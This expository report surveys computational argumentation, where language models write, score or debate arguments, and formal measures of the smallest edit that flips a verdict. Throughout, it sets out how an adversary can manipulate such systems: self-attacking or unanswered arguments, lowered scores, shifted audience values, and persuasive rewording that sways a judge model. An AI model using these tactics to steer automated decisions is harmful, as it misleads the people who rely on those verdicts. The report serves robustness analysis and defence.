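# Manipulating AI systems that reason by argument, and measuring the smallest change that alters their conclusions

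## How a machine reaches a verdict from conflicting arguments

Computational argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that treats a dispute as a set of arguments, some of which count against others, and uses a fixed procedure to decide which to accept. Such programs can check a factual claim, weigh a complaint or compare treatments for a patient. In some recent systems, a language model writes the arguments and a formula weighs them. In others, several language models argue in ordinary prose, and a vote or another model decides the outcome.

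Someone who wants a different verdict can add an argument, hide one, slightly change a score, or present one side's case more persuasively than it deserves. This report calls such hostile acts by people or programs "manipulation" because the field already uses "attack" for a link between two arguments.

If deleting one sentence turns an approval into a refusal, the verdict was fragile, however confident it looked. Researchers measure this fragility by specifying which edits an adversary can make and how much each edit counts, then looking for the combination with the smallest total that changes the verdict. To understand this measure, we first need to know how the system reaches a verdict.

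### The argument graph

Most of the theory goes back to Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, which represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a record of which argument attacks which. This representation leaves out each argument's premises, wording and author, so an argument's role depends only on the attacks it makes and receives. Researchers call this structure an abstract argumentation framework. A shorter name is "argument graph", since the structure can be drawn with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack.

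Suppose a customer wants their money back and a program has to decide. The file holds three arguments:

- t: "grant the refund"
- b: "the receipt is forged"
- c: "the shop confirmed the receipt"

Here b attacks t, and c attacks b. The target is t, the argument the user cares about, and the verdict is whether t is accepted or rejected.

Most people see at once that t should be accepted, because nothing attacks c and c defeats b. Dung based his guiding principle on an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best", and illustrated it with two people from warring countries who argue over which government is blocking negotiations. Each blames the other side for refusing recognition. Then one adds that the other's government is a terrorist government, and wins because the other doesn't reply.

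The scheme is so general because it leaves out the content of the arguments. Dung showed that several established systems for reasoning with incomplete information, including default logic and logic programming, are special cases of it. A theorem about argument graphs can therefore also apply to these systems. However, a single edit to the graph may not correspond to a single edit to the system behind it. For example, deleting one fact from a database can remove a dozen arguments that relied on it.

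### Which arguments may stand together

Larger graphs are hard to judge by intuition, so the theory relies on definitions. A semantics is a rule that determines which sets of arguments one may accept together, and each set it allows is an extension.

A set is conflict-free if no member attacks itself or another member. In the refund case, the conflict-free sets are the empty set, {t}, {b}, {c} and {c, t}. A set defends an argument if each of the argument's attackers is attacked by a member of the set. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. This rules out {t}, because b attacks t and t doesn't attack b, and {b}, because c attacks b and b doesn't attack c. The admissible sets are the empty set, {c} and {c, t}.

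The three best-known semantics differ in which admissible sets they accept. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. In the refund case, this is {c, t}. A stable extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. The set {c, t} is also stable, because c attacks b, the only argument outside the set. The set {c} is not stable, because it doesn't attack t.

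The grounded extension comes from a construction. Start with nothing, collect every argument that the current set defends, and repeat until the set stops changing:

1. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers. There is one, so the set becomes {c}.
2. The set {c} still defends c, and it now defends t, whose only attacker is b. It does not defend b, because nothing attacks c. The set becomes {c, t}.
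3. The set {c, t} defends c and t and nothing else, so the construction stops.

All three semantics agree on {c, t} because the graph has no cycles. Dung proved that a graph with no endless chain of attackers has exactly one extension that is grounded, preferred and stable at once. A finite graph meets this condition exactly when it has no cycles. The choice of semantics starts to matter when arguments attack each other in a loop.

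Loops arise easily. Suppose someone adds an attack from b back to c, arguing that a clerk who confirms a forged receipt has confirmed nothing. Every argument now has an attacker, so the grounded construction collects nothing in its first step and the grounded extension is empty. There are two preferred extensions, {c, t} and {b}, and both are stable. The first supports giving the customer the refund, and the second opposes it.

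Whether t is accepted depends on how strict a standard is used. An argument is credulously accepted if it belongs to at least one extension, and sceptically accepted if it belongs to every one. Under the preferred semantics, t is still credulously accepted but no longer sceptically accepted. Under the grounded semantics, it is no longer accepted at all. Adding one attack has therefore changed the verdict under two of these standards but not the third, so any claim about how robust a verdict is has to specify the semantics and the kind of acceptance.

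An argument that attacks itself can never join a conflict-free set, and if nothing else attacks it, no stable extension can exist. *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex, 2010) restates a known result that only graphs with a cycle of odd length can lack a stable extension, and a self-attack is the shortest such cycle. When there is no stable extension, the usual convention counts every argument as sceptically accepted, as *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019) notes, because "every extension contains it" is trivially true.

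Suppose someone adds an argument to the refund file that attacks itself and is connected to nothing else. The graph then has no stable extension, so under stable semantics "grant the refund" and "the receipt is forged" are both sceptically accepted, and neither is credulously accepted. The preferred extension remains {c, t}. Dung defended graphs without stable extensions as meaningful descriptions of a messy world, and he was probably right, but they are a vulnerability in a system that strangers can write to. Cayrol and colleagues exclude this case by definition, because in their account of change a newly added argument cannot attack itself.

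### Two ways language models come in

Plain argument graphs cannot represent an argument as weak. A scored argument graph, called a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework in the literature, gives each argument a starting score between 0 and 1. It includes supports as well as attacks, and a formula turns the starting scores into final strengths.

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) uses such graphs in a method called ArgLLMs. Given a claim, a language model writes one argument for it and one against. In the deeper version it then writes one for and one against each of those, which makes a tree of seven arguments including the claim. In response to a second prompt, the model rates its confidence that each argument is valid, from 0 to 100 per cent, and these ratings become the starting scores. The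 claim starts either at a neutral 0.5 or at the model's own estimate. The system then applies a fixed formula from the outermost arguments inward to the claim, and returns "true" if the claim's final strength exceeds 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, the claim was that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The model gave the supporting argument 0.85 and the attacking one 0.70, the claim ended at 0.75, and the system answered "true". The same model had answered "false" both when asked directly and when told to reason step by step.

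Everything after the scoring is deterministic, so a person who dislikes the verdict can identify the argument responsible and change it. Freedman and colleagues show this with a claim that their system had wrongly labelled false. A user spots a fallacy in the attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which flips the verdict to true. The researchers rightly present this as a virtue, which they call contestability. But the example also shows that changing one score can be enough to reverse a verdict, and the formula works the same way whether the person changing the score is right or lying.

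*ArgLLM-App* (2026) describes a later, interactive version of the design that draws the tree for the user, using the claim that Ukraine will join the EU before 2030 as its example. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) also builds on the design, but trains both the model that writes the arguments and the model that scores them, whereas ArgLLMs used existing models without further training. It also adds "uncertain" as a third possible verdict.

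Some methods also use Dung's unscored graphs. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, divide the existing methods into four stages: building the arguments and their links, assessing them, applying the semantics, and turning the result into a decision. One of their own two methods checks facts against retrieved documents. Each document becomes an argument, a model estimates its credibility, and where two documents contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other. Because credibility falls along every attack, the attacks cannot form a cycle, and by Dung's theorem all three semantics give the same result. The program computes the grounded extension by the same steps that gave {c, t} above. A language model then receives the question, all the documents, their credibility scores and the list of accepted documents, and writes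 the final answer, which the formal guarantees do not cover.

The other approach uses no graph. Several language models answer a question, read each other's answers, object and revise, and after some rounds the system produces a final result. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of this technique, the earliest from 2023, covering 151 distinct set-ups. The group as a whole decides in 52.3 per cent of the set-ups, and a designated judge model in 39.1 per cent. Of the 97 set-ups that specify a rule for reaching the result, 46.4 per cent take a majority vote and 20.6 per cent wait for consensus. Almost all the exchanges (99.3 per cent) are in natural language, and 86.1 per cent of the set-ups pass messages on word for word. The search for studies ended in July 2025, so the review misses newer designs, but the pattern is lopsided enough that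 it probably still holds.

In the refund case, one model would write that the customer deserves the money, another that the receipt looks forged, and a third that the shop confirmed the purchase. A judge model would then read the transcript. No one has recorded that the confirmation (c) attacks the forgery claim (b), and the judge may or may not detect it. The smallest change that alters the verdict is therefore hard to define, because there is no list of recorded attacks to delete and a change of tone might matter as much as a new fact. Experimenters measure behaviour instead, often using the flip rate, which is the share of a model's answers that change after it sees a counter-argument.

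Some designs combine prose arguments with structured labels. In *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (Stan and Napoletano, 2026), three models deliberate in prose but label each contribution as a proposal, a challenge or a concession. The method for combining their answers discards the prose and uses only the labels, which show who backed or opposed which answer.

### What an adversary can reach

In the refund example, someone who wants the program to refuse may be able to tamper with the graph, the audience's values, the scores, the conduct of the dialogue, or the text, depending on the system.

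Someone with access to the graph can simply delete c. Nothing then attacks b, so t is no longer accepted. Cayrol and colleagues distinguish four elementary edits: adding or removing an attack, and adding or removing an argument along with its attacks. Outsiders will usually find it easier to add than to remove, because anyone can send in another complaint or publish another web page, but deleting the shop's confirmation requires access to the shop's records.

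Whether an attack succeeds can depend on the audience's values. *Robustness in Single-Audience Value-based Abstract Argumentation*, by Fazzinga, Flesca and Furfaro, studies a model in which each argument promotes a social value, and an attack has no effect if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. Suppose b promotes the prevention of fraud and c promotes trust in staff. If someone persuades the audience, or whoever describes the audience to the program, that preventing fraud matters more than trusting staff, c's attack on b no longer has any effect. The customer then does not get the money, even though the three arguments and the arrows between them have not changed.

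When arguments have scores, the adversary can weaken one argument without removing any. If the starting score of "the shop confirmed the receipt" drops far enough, b regains most of its strength and lowers t's score below the threshold.

Manipulation can be subtler in a dialogue, because the graph contains only what the parties choose to bring up. The shop's representative may know that a colleague confirmed the receipt but not mention it. They may also claim the receipt is forged without believing it, or raise so many objections that the judge runs out of time before the confirmation comes up.

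The last target is the wording of the arguments, which is perhaps the easiest one to attack with language models. The adversary keeps the same three arguments but rewrites "the receipt is forged" as two fluent paragraphs about ink density and serial numbers. This changes nothing in Dung's framework, which represents arguments without their wording, but a judge model reads little besides the wording. Stan and Napoletano studied a method that reads panel members' arguments before combining their answers. They found that those arguments could cause the method to go wrong, and on one dataset it did so more often than a plain vote.

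These routes overlap when a language model builds the graph, because manipulating the text can also change the graph. A persuasive document can receive a higher credibility estimate, and in the fact-checking method of Han and colleagues, a higher estimate can reverse an attack so that the document under attack becomes the attacker. A proof that the verdict survives, say, two edits to the graph still holds, but it doesn't limit how many edits one persuasive document can cause.

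### How hard the questions are

In theorems about manipulation, a question is often "NP-complete" or worse. These labels classify yes-or-no questions by the resources a method needs on the worst input of a given size. Dvořák and Dunne explain the main classes through witnesses in *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity*. P contains the questions that some method answers in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the input size, such as whether t is in the grounded extension. A question is in NP if every yes has a short witness that one can check quickly. For example, an admissible set containing t shows that some preferred extension contains t. A question is in coNP if every no has such a witness. For example, a single stable extension without t refutes the statement that all stable extensions contain t. At the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, even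 checking the witness takes an NP or coNP search. Sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics is at this level, because anyone who produces a preferred extension without t must also show that no larger admissible set contains that extension. PSPACE includes all of these classes and allows any amount of time, as long as the memory needed stays within a fixed power of the input size. Questions about who can force a win in a game of alternating moves are typically in PSPACE. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it.

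Robustness questions fit this scheme. When a verdict is quick to compute, as a grounded one is, deciding whether some set of five edits can overturn it is at worst an NP problem, with the five edits as the witness. Deciding whether the verdict is safe against every such set is at worst a coNP problem, since a defender has to rule out every set while an adversary needs to find only one. If computing the verdict already takes a search, questions about edits can be one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

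No one knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-complete problem, and trying every possibility is impractical. A graph with 100 arguments has about 10^30 subsets, and checking a trillion per second would take about 40 billion years. But these labels describe the worst input, and most inputs are much easier. Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, in *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*, report how competing programs did in 2025 on 322 graphs of at least 100 arguments each, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per graph. With each failure counted as 2,400 seconds, the program mu-toksia averaged 88 seconds on credulous acceptance and 127 seconds on sceptical acceptance under the preferred semantics. These averages imply that it failed on at most 11 graphs for credulous acceptance, the NP-complete task, and at most 17 for sceptical acceptance, the second-level one.

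Part of the reason is the structure of the graphs. Dvořák, Pichler and Woltran (2011) credit Dunne with showing that many of these problems take only linear time on graphs of bounded tree-width, which are roughly those close to a tree in shape. The seven-argument trees of ArgLLMs are about as easy as inputs get. A proof that finding the best manipulation is NP-hard therefore gives a defender little protection, since the adversary has to solve only the graph they are attacking. The competition results also don't establish what would happen under hostile conditions, because the organisers drew their graphs from benchmark collections and picked most target arguments at random. Someone who can add arguments to a live system could try to steer it towards the hard cases.

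## Theorems on the smallest edit that changes a verdict

In the refund file, "the shop confirmed the receipt" (c) attacks "the receipt is forged" (b), and b attacks "grant the refund" (t). If an adversary deletes the attack from c to b, the customer loses the refund after a single edit. Whether one edit is worryingly few depends on what else the adversary could have done, so the definition must first specify which edits are allowed.

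### Counting edits

In 2012 Baumann, in *What Does it Take to Enforce an Argument?*, introduced a simple way to count. The distance between two argument graphs is the number of attacks that appear in one but not in the other. If graph F has the set of attacks R and graph G has the set R′, then

d(F, G) = |R \ R′| + |R′ \ R|

The first term counts the deleted attacks and the second counts the inserted ones. Adding an argument does not itself add to the total, because an argument with no attacks to or from it neither creates nor settles a conflict.

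The distance to change is defined for a fixed target, semantics, kind of acceptance and set of permitted edits. It is the smallest d(F, G) over all graphs G that the permitted edits can produce from F and in which the target's verdict differs from its verdict in F. If no such graph exists, the distance is infinite. The robustness degree is the largest number of edits that can never alter the verdict, and it equals the distance minus one. If some edits are harder to make than others, each gets its own weight, and the sum of the weights replaces the count.

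Suppose the adversary can only delete attacks. With one confirmation in the file, the distance is 1. If a second employee also confirmed the receipt, deleting one confirmation's attack on b leaves the other in place, so the adversary needs two deletions. If the adversary can also insert attacks, one edit is enough in both cases, because they can make t attack itself. Under the grounded semantics, the distances are as follows:

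| Permitted edits | One confirmation | Two confirmations |
|---|---|---|
| Delete attacks | 1 | 2 |
| Delete or insert any attack | 1 | 1 |
| Delete any attack, or insert any attack except one on t | 1 | 2 |
| Add arguments that attack nothing already in the file | infinite | infinite |

In the third row, a single edit can defeat one of the confirmations or cut it off from b, but the other confirmation still defeats b.

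In one of Baumann's examples, getting three arguments accepted together takes one edit if every kind of edit is allowed, takes two if attacks can't be deleted, and is impossible if new arguments can't attack old ones. He also compares two graphs that differ by a single attack but have the same single preferred extension. Getting a certain rejected argument accepted using only additions takes one edit in one graph and two in the other. Knowing everything a system currently accepts is therefore not enough to tell how many edits would make it accept something else.

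### One edit defeats any accepted argument

The self-attack trick works on every graph, because no extension can contain an argument that attacks itself. The adversary can also exclude t by adding a new, unattacked argument x that attacks t. No set can then defend t against x, so no admissible set contains t. Grounded, preferred and stable extensions are all admissible, so none of them contains t.

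So if the adversary can insert one attack on the target, every credulously accepted argument in every graph has a distance to change of exactly 1 and a robustness degree of 0. Adding a thousand confirmations to the refund file would not change either number. Adding a new attacker is a well-known technique, and *Constraints and changes* (Doutre and Mailly, 2018) describes work by Rienstra in which an agent uses it to get an argument rejected. These numbers are therefore uninformative about robustness unless the permitted edits are restricted.

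The two tricks differ under stable semantics. Once t attacks itself, the refund graph has no stable extension, because t can't belong to one, c doesn't attack t, and b is defeated. By the usual convention, every argument is then sceptically accepted, including t, so the adversary has ended the refund's credulous acceptance but not its sceptical acceptance. With the new attacker x, {c, x} is a stable extension, and t is rejected by both standards.

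*If Nothing Is Accepted* (Baumann and Ulbricht, 2019) removes this oddity by requiring at least one extension before anything counts as sceptically accepted. This definition is sensible, but it allows another kind of manipulation. Adding an isolated argument that attacks itself still destroys every stable extension, and under this definition every argument in the file then loses its acceptance. The edit requires only one attack, which doesn't involve the target.

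Grounded and preferred semantics are immune to this. *Enforcement in Formal Argumentation* (Baumann, Doutre and colleagues, 2021) restates a theorem that, under both semantics, every accepted argument stays accepted if the new arguments attack none of the old ones. This is why the last row of the table is infinite, and a good reason to avoid stable semantics in a system that accepts submissions from strangers.

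An adversary can also exploit the repair of a graph that has lost its extensions. Baumann and Ulbricht study the case where a designer removes as little as possible until something is accepted again. In one of their examples, a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks a, d attacks a, and both e and f attack d, which leaves no stable extension. Removing e and f produces the extension {b, d}, while removing only the attack from a to b produces {a, b, e, f}. Every removal is necessary in each repair, but d is accepted after the first and a after the second, so whoever chooses the repair decides which of the two is accepted.

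A designer could forbid new attacks on the target. This gives informative numbers, as the third row of the table shows, but it also excludes honest objections such as "the customer already got the money back". Giving more weight to edits that require forged evidence seems better, although someone has to set the weights. Another problem is that the count ignores replies to the adversary. If the shop attacks x with an unattacked argument of its own, t is accepted again, and this also takes one attack. Doutre and Mailly describe a model by Dimopoulos and colleagues that is closer to what a defender needs. It divides the graph into a fixed part, an uncertain part and a part the defender controls. The task is to find which of the controlled arguments will keep the target accepted whatever happens in the uncertain part.

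### Getting an argument accepted

An adversary who wants more than a refusal might try to make the system accept "the receipt is forged", so that the shop bans the customer. Self-attacks don't help here. Researchers use the term "enforcement" for editing a graph so that a chosen argument or set of arguments becomes accepted. Strict enforcement makes the chosen set exactly an extension, while non-strict enforcement allows the extension to contain other arguments too. The non-strict version is usually the relevant one for a verdict on one target.

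Baumann and Brewka introduced the problem in 2010 and worked out when it has a solution. They had in mind a debate, where people can add arguments but can't withdraw what anyone has already said. If two of the chosen arguments attack each other, no addition can help, because that attack remains. Strict enforcement also fails if the chosen set doesn't defend itself and every new attack has to involve a new argument, because the missing defence would then have to come from outside the set.

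Non-strict enforcement is much easier, because adding one new argument that attacks everything outside a conflict-free set can make that set part of an extension. Baumann and colleagues show that this works for any conflict-free set under ten semantics, including all those discussed here.

That recipe often makes more changes than necessary, and Baumann found the exact minimum. If the adversary can only add material and wants the set S accepted under the preferred semantics, each conflict-free set S′ containing S gives a count of the arguments that attack S′ without being attacked by S′ in return. The minimum change is the smallest of these counts. For stable semantics, the count instead includes every argument outside S′ that S′ doesn't attack.

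For "the receipt is forged", the only candidate is {b}, since both other arguments conflict with b. Only c attacks b unanswered, so the adversary needs one edit. Two confirmations require two edits, and fifty require fifty. Allowing deletions doesn't lower these numbers, because the adversary still has to deal with each confirmation separately.

Extra evidence therefore protects against an adversary who wants b accepted, but not against one who wants t rejected. More generally, one of Baumann's bounds implies that, if all edits are allowed, forcing a single argument into an extension takes at most n changes in a graph of n arguments. Forcing an argument out takes at most one change. A system that refuses whenever the target isn't accepted is therefore easiest to manipulate into refusing.

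The smallest edit can also be several steps away from the target argument. An example from Baumann and colleagues can be recast as a refund dispute. Two objections attack the refund: the receipt is forged, and the return period has ended. A manager's waiver attacks both objections, but a note that the waiver has expired attacks the waiver. Someone who wants the refund accepted could attack each objection, which is an edit of size 2. Attacking the expiry note is an edit of size 1, because the waiver then defeats both objections. A reviewer who checks only for attacks on the target and its immediate attackers would miss this edit.

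Baumann also proved that being able to add attacks between existing arguments doesn't reduce the smallest edit needed for non-strict enforcement under stable or preferred semantics. The minimum is the same for someone who can only add new arguments that no existing argument attacks. A designer who prevents new attacks between existing arguments, but lets strangers add unattacked arguments, therefore doesn't increase the size of the edit needed.

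In 2015, Coste-Marquis and colleagues studied the opposite case, in which the arguments are fixed but attacks between them can be added or deleted. Wallner, Niskanen and Järvisalo (2017), in *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Extension Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, justify such changes on the grounds that people leave premises unstated, so whoever builds the graph has to guess at some of the attacks, and those guesses can be revised. The same reasoning applies to graphs a language model extracts from text.

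With the arguments fixed, enforcement always succeeds for a non-empty set. The crudest method is to delete every attack and then make each chosen argument attack every argument outside the set. To find the smallest edit, Coste-Marquis and colleagues treated the task as an optimisation problem. Each possible attack is a variable, set to 1 if the attack is present and 0 if absent. Constraints require the chosen arguments to be in an extension, and a solver minimises the number of variables that change.

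Success in this sense can be partial. In an example from Doutre and Mailly, the only stable extension is {a1, a4}, and an agent wants {a2, a3} accepted. Adding an attack from a2 to a1 makes {a2, a3} a stable extension, but {a1, a4} remains one too. The agent's chosen arguments are now credulously but not sceptically accepted, so a cautious system would still not act on them. Doutre and Mailly also give a case in which switching from stable to preferred semantics gets the desired set accepted without any edits to the graph. An attacker could therefore gain more from access to a configuration file than from access to the arguments. A change in the audience's values can also disable several attacks at once, so counting each disabled attack as a separate edit would overstate the size of the change.

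### How hard it is to find the cheapest edit

It is easy to decide whether non-strict enforcement by adding arguments is possible, because you only have to check that the chosen arguments don't attack each other. Finding the fewest changes needed is harder. Wallner and colleagues studied the version where the set of arguments is fixed and only the attacks can change, and asked whether at most k changes are enough. The table lists their main results next to the difficulty of ordinary credulous acceptance.

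| Semantics | Is an argument in some extension? | Can k changes put a set inside an extension? | Can k changes make a set exactly an extension? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | NP-complete | P |
| Preferred | NP-complete | NP-complete | complete for the second level |

The middle question is NP-complete for stable and preferred semantics because, when k is zero, it becomes the problem of deciding whether the argument is already credulously accepted, which is itself NP-complete.

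The grounded extension is quick to compute, so under the grounded semantics the difficulty has to come from choosing the edits. Wallner and colleagues proved that this choice is hard by turning a logical formula with n variables into an argument graph. Each variable becomes two arguments, "true" and "false", that attack each other. An editor allowed n edits can settle each variable by deleting one of its two attacks. The rest of the graph is built so that the target arguments enter the grounded extension only if the chosen values satisfy the formula. The graph contains n + 1 copies of that part, so n edits leave at least one copy intact. A fast method for finding the smallest set of edits would therefore quickly decide whether any given formula can be satisfied.

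The stable entry in the last column differs from the others because the editor has no real choices to make. They have to delete every attack inside the chosen set and add one attack on each outside argument that the set doesn't already attack. Coste-Marquis and colleagues used an optimisation solver for this case, but it turned out to be unnecessary.

Strict enforcement is harder under preferred semantics because the chosen set must be as large as possible as well as admissible. An edit that makes the set admissible fails if it also creates a larger admissible set containing it.

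Wallner and colleagues then wrote a program, Pakota, that solves these problems exactly. It translates the graph into logical conditions that must hold and, for each possible attack, a preference for leaving it unchanged. A general-purpose solver then finds a solution that violates as few preferences as possible. For the second-level problems, Pakota solves an easier version first and checks the answer. If it finds a counterexample, it rules out that answer and tries again.

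Tests of Pakota used random graphs in which each possible attack was present with a probability between 5 and 30 per cent. The chosen sets held between 5 and 30 per cent of the arguments, picked at random. There were 400 test cases for each graph size, with a limit of 900 seconds per case. On the NP-complete problems tested, including non-strict enforcement under stable and preferred semantics, the solver with the best median times finished most cases with 350 arguments in under a second. For strict enforcement under preferred semantics, Pakota solved most cases with 175 arguments within a second.

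Some cases hit the time limit, and real disputes don't look like random graphs. The tests also concerned getting fairly large sets of arguments accepted, whereas an adversary often cares about only one. Even so, the graphs were large compared with the seven-argument trees that ArgLLMs build, and the tests ran on processors that were already old in 2017.

Two related programs come closer to measuring robustness. In *Optimal Status Enforcement in Abstract Argumentation*, Niskanen, Wallner and Järvisalo look for the nearest graph in which chosen arguments are accepted and others are rejected. A defender could find the fewest edits needed to overturn the target by listing it among the arguments to reject, as long as the program also rules out the forbidden edits. Otherwise the self-attack trick makes the answer 1 every time. They later took up the grounded case in *Extension Enforcement under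 Grounded Semantics in Abstract Argumentation*, because existing enforcement systems didn't support it. The University of Helsinki's *Pakota (and Maadoita)* page offers both of its enforcement solvers and the test cases as free downloads, so an adversary has the same tools as a defender.

### Rejecting an argument while earlier opinions survive

Most of this work is about acceptance. *From Acceptance to Rejection in Abstract Argumentation* (Heine and Ulbricht, 2024) studies rejection instead. It sorts arguments into accepted, rejected and undecided, and counts an argument as rejected only if an accepted argument attacks it, which is a stricter condition than being outside every extension. In the refund graph, making t attack itself only leaves t undecided, because no accepted argument attacks it. Adding a new, unattacked argument that attacks t gets t rejected.

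Heine and Ulbricht call a set of arguments rejected if exactly those arguments are rejected in at least one acceptable way of sorting the graph. They also count each added argument as well as each added attack, so the new argument and its attack together count as two changes.

The main example is a debate about climate change. Dagobert says that people must stop climate change as soon as possible. Bob replies that climate change is natural. Anna attacks Bob's view but would rather adapt to climate change than prevent it. Carol prefers prevention, and she and Anna attack each other. The debate has two stable extensions, one with Anna's and Dagobert's arguments and the other with Bob's and Carol's. Dagobert wants both Anna's and Bob's arguments rejected.

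He could add a new argument that attacks both of them. This works, but the only stable extension is then Carol, Dagobert and the new argument, so both earlier extensions are lost. Heine and Ulbricht therefore consider a stricter requirement called consensus preservation, under which every existing extension must remain one after the edit. If Anna and Bob attack the new argument in return, both earlier extensions survive alongside the new one. This edit costs 5, for one argument and four attacks. The new argument doesn't need to attack Anna, since Carol already does, so the cost drops to 4.

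A smaller edit is to have Dagobert attack Bob's argument directly. This edit has size 1, and it adds the coalition of Carol and Dagobert while keeping the other two. Having Carol attack Bob instead is also an edit of size 1, but Bob and Carol can then no longer stand together, so their coalition is lost. Two edits of the same size can therefore have very different side effects on the other coalitions, which the distance to change doesn't measure.

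Under stable semantics, consensus cannot be preserved if the adversary adds only arguments that the old ones cannot attack. A new argument that nothing attacks belongs to every stable extension, so no old extension survives unchanged. Adding more arguments to attack it doesn't help, because every stable extension still contains at least one new argument. If the old arguments can attack the new ones, a consensus-preserving solution exists whenever rejection is possible, under both stable and preferred semantics. If the adversary can only add attacks between existing arguments, deciding whether such a solution exists is intractable. Grounded semantics has only one extension, which consensus preservation keeps unchanged, so a solution exists only if the set is already rejected.

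Consensus preservation also limits what an adversary can achieve. If t belongs to an extension that has to survive, t remains credulously accepted, and the adversary can only create a rival extension without t. In the refund file, the attack from b back to c does this under the preferred semantics, because {b} joins {c, t} as a second extension. This manipulation may be harder to notice than an outright reversal, because someone checking whether the old position is still defensible would find that it is. For a system that acts only on sceptically accepted arguments, the effect is the same as a reversal.

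### Whether hardness protects the verdict

Finding the smallest edit is hard, but an adversary may be satisfied with any edit they can make. Adding a new unattacked argument against t is an obvious way to defeat t, and attacking everything outside a chosen set is just as simple. Hardness matters only when edits are so difficult or conspicuous that the adversary needs a solution close to the minimum. Even then, Pakota's results suggest that they could often find one quickly on graphs with a few hundred arguments.

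Small budgets are also easy to search. A graph with 100 arguments has 10,000 possible attacks, counting self-attacks, and each edit inserts or deletes one. That makes 10,000 single edits and about 50 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can try because computing a grounded extension is fast. Five edits give about 8 × 10^17 combinations, which are too many to try one by one in practice, so the search needs a cleverer method.

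The hardness may be a bigger problem for the defender, who has to rule out every combination of edits. If the solver runs out of time, the defender has no guarantee, while the adversary may already have found a usable edit. But when an exact solver finishes, it proves that no edit smaller than the one it found would change the verdict. Defenders therefore benefit from fast solvers, even though adversaries can use them too.

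Such a proof is only as reliable as the graph it uses. Rapberger and Ulbricht (2023) show in *On Dynamics in Structured Argumentation Formalisms* that two different knowledge bases can produce the same graph in systems that build their arguments from rules and assumptions. In the refund example, one shop might assume that its scanner works and infer that the receipt is forged, while another has the forgery on record as an established fact. The arguments and attacks are the same in both shops, but the customer can defeat the forgery claim in the first by showing that the scanner was broken, while no new fact can defeat it in the second. Any distance computed from the graph alone is the same for both shops.

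Rapberger and Ulbricht also prove that deciding whether a conclusion can be enforced is intractable in general for such rule-based systems, although the corresponding basic question for plain graphs is easy. This is again a worst-case result, and they identify a restricted class of rule-based systems for which the question is easy. Choosing a system from that class makes it easier for a designer to check robustness, but also easier for an adversary to search for an attack.

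## Other formal measures of how firmly an argument stands

The distance to change is the size of the smallest edit that overturns a verdict. Two refund files can have the same distance even though one has a single weak spot and the other has a dozen. Other measures capture some of these differences, but not all are measures of resistance to an adversary.

### Counting harmless additions

*On Looking for Local Expansion Invariants in Argumentation Semantics* (Bistarelli, Santini and Taticchi, 2018) measures the largest number of attacks that someone can add between existing arguments, one at a time, if every addition must leave the graph's accepted sets exactly the same. It allows no other kind of edit.

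In the refund file, the shop's confirmation (c) attacks the forgery claim (b), which attacks the refund (t), and the admissible sets are the empty set, {c} and {c, t}. Three arguments allow nine possible attacks, of which seven are missing. Making b attack itself leaves the admissible sets unchanged, because b was in none of them. An attack from b on c can then be added without changing them either, since c attacks b in return and b can no longer join any set. Each of the other five additions changes the admissible sets. Four put c or t in conflict with itself or with the other, and an attack from t on b makes {t} admissible because t no longer needs c to defend it. The measure is therefore 2. If self-attacks are forbidden, it drops to 0, because an attack from b on c then makes {b} admissible.

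The measure describes the whole graph, so it also counts helpful edits as disturbances. In one of Bistarelli and colleagues' examples, argument 1 attacks 2, 2 attacks 3, and argument 4 is unconnected. Adding an attack from 4 on 2 counts as a disturbance because it makes {3, 4} admissible. In the refund file, this would be a second employee's note starting to count against the forgery claim, which would help the customer.

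A more serious problem is that the measure follows the longest harmless sequence, while an adversary would look for a harmful edit. Allowing more harmless additions doesn't necessarily make a graph's accepted sets harder to change, although Bistarelli and colleagues suggest it does. Suppose someone adds a second forgery claim to the file, which also attacks t and which c also defeats. The number of harmless additions rises from 2 to 7, mostly because attacks from the two defeated claims on themselves, each other and c can be added without effect. But the refund is no safer, because an adversary who could previously win by deleting one particular attack can now win by deleting either of two.

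Knowing which additions are harmless is still useful, because a program doesn't have to recompute the accepted sets after one of them.

### Counting the ways to lower an argument's status

Decision-makers often give as few reasons as possible for their decisions, because each extra reason can be appealed against. In *Formalising an Aspect of Argument Strength*, Prakken bases a measure on this intuition, counting the ways new arguments could lower the target argument's status from accepted to undecided or rejected, or from undecided to rejected.

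A defeat point is a minimal set of arguments such that an opponent can lower the target argument's status by adding permitted arguments that attack every member of the set. Which arguments are permitted depends on the rules of the discussion and on the collection of all arguments that anyone could still bring. Of two arguments, the one with the better current status is stronger. If their status is the same, the one with fewer defeat points is stronger.

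In the refund file, the count depends on what people can still say:

- If someone could bring an unanswerable objection to t and another to c, there are two defeat points, {t} and {c}.
- If forgery is the only possible objection to t, there is one, {c}.
- If nobody can challenge the shop's confirmation either, there are none.

If the count is zero, no permitted addition can lower the status of t. The Dutch police software described later in this report checks for something close to this. Prakken also converts the count into a score, giving an accepted argument with n defeat points a score of 0.5 + 1/(2(n + 1)). The three cases, with counts of 2, 1 and 0, therefore score 0.67, 0.75 and 1.

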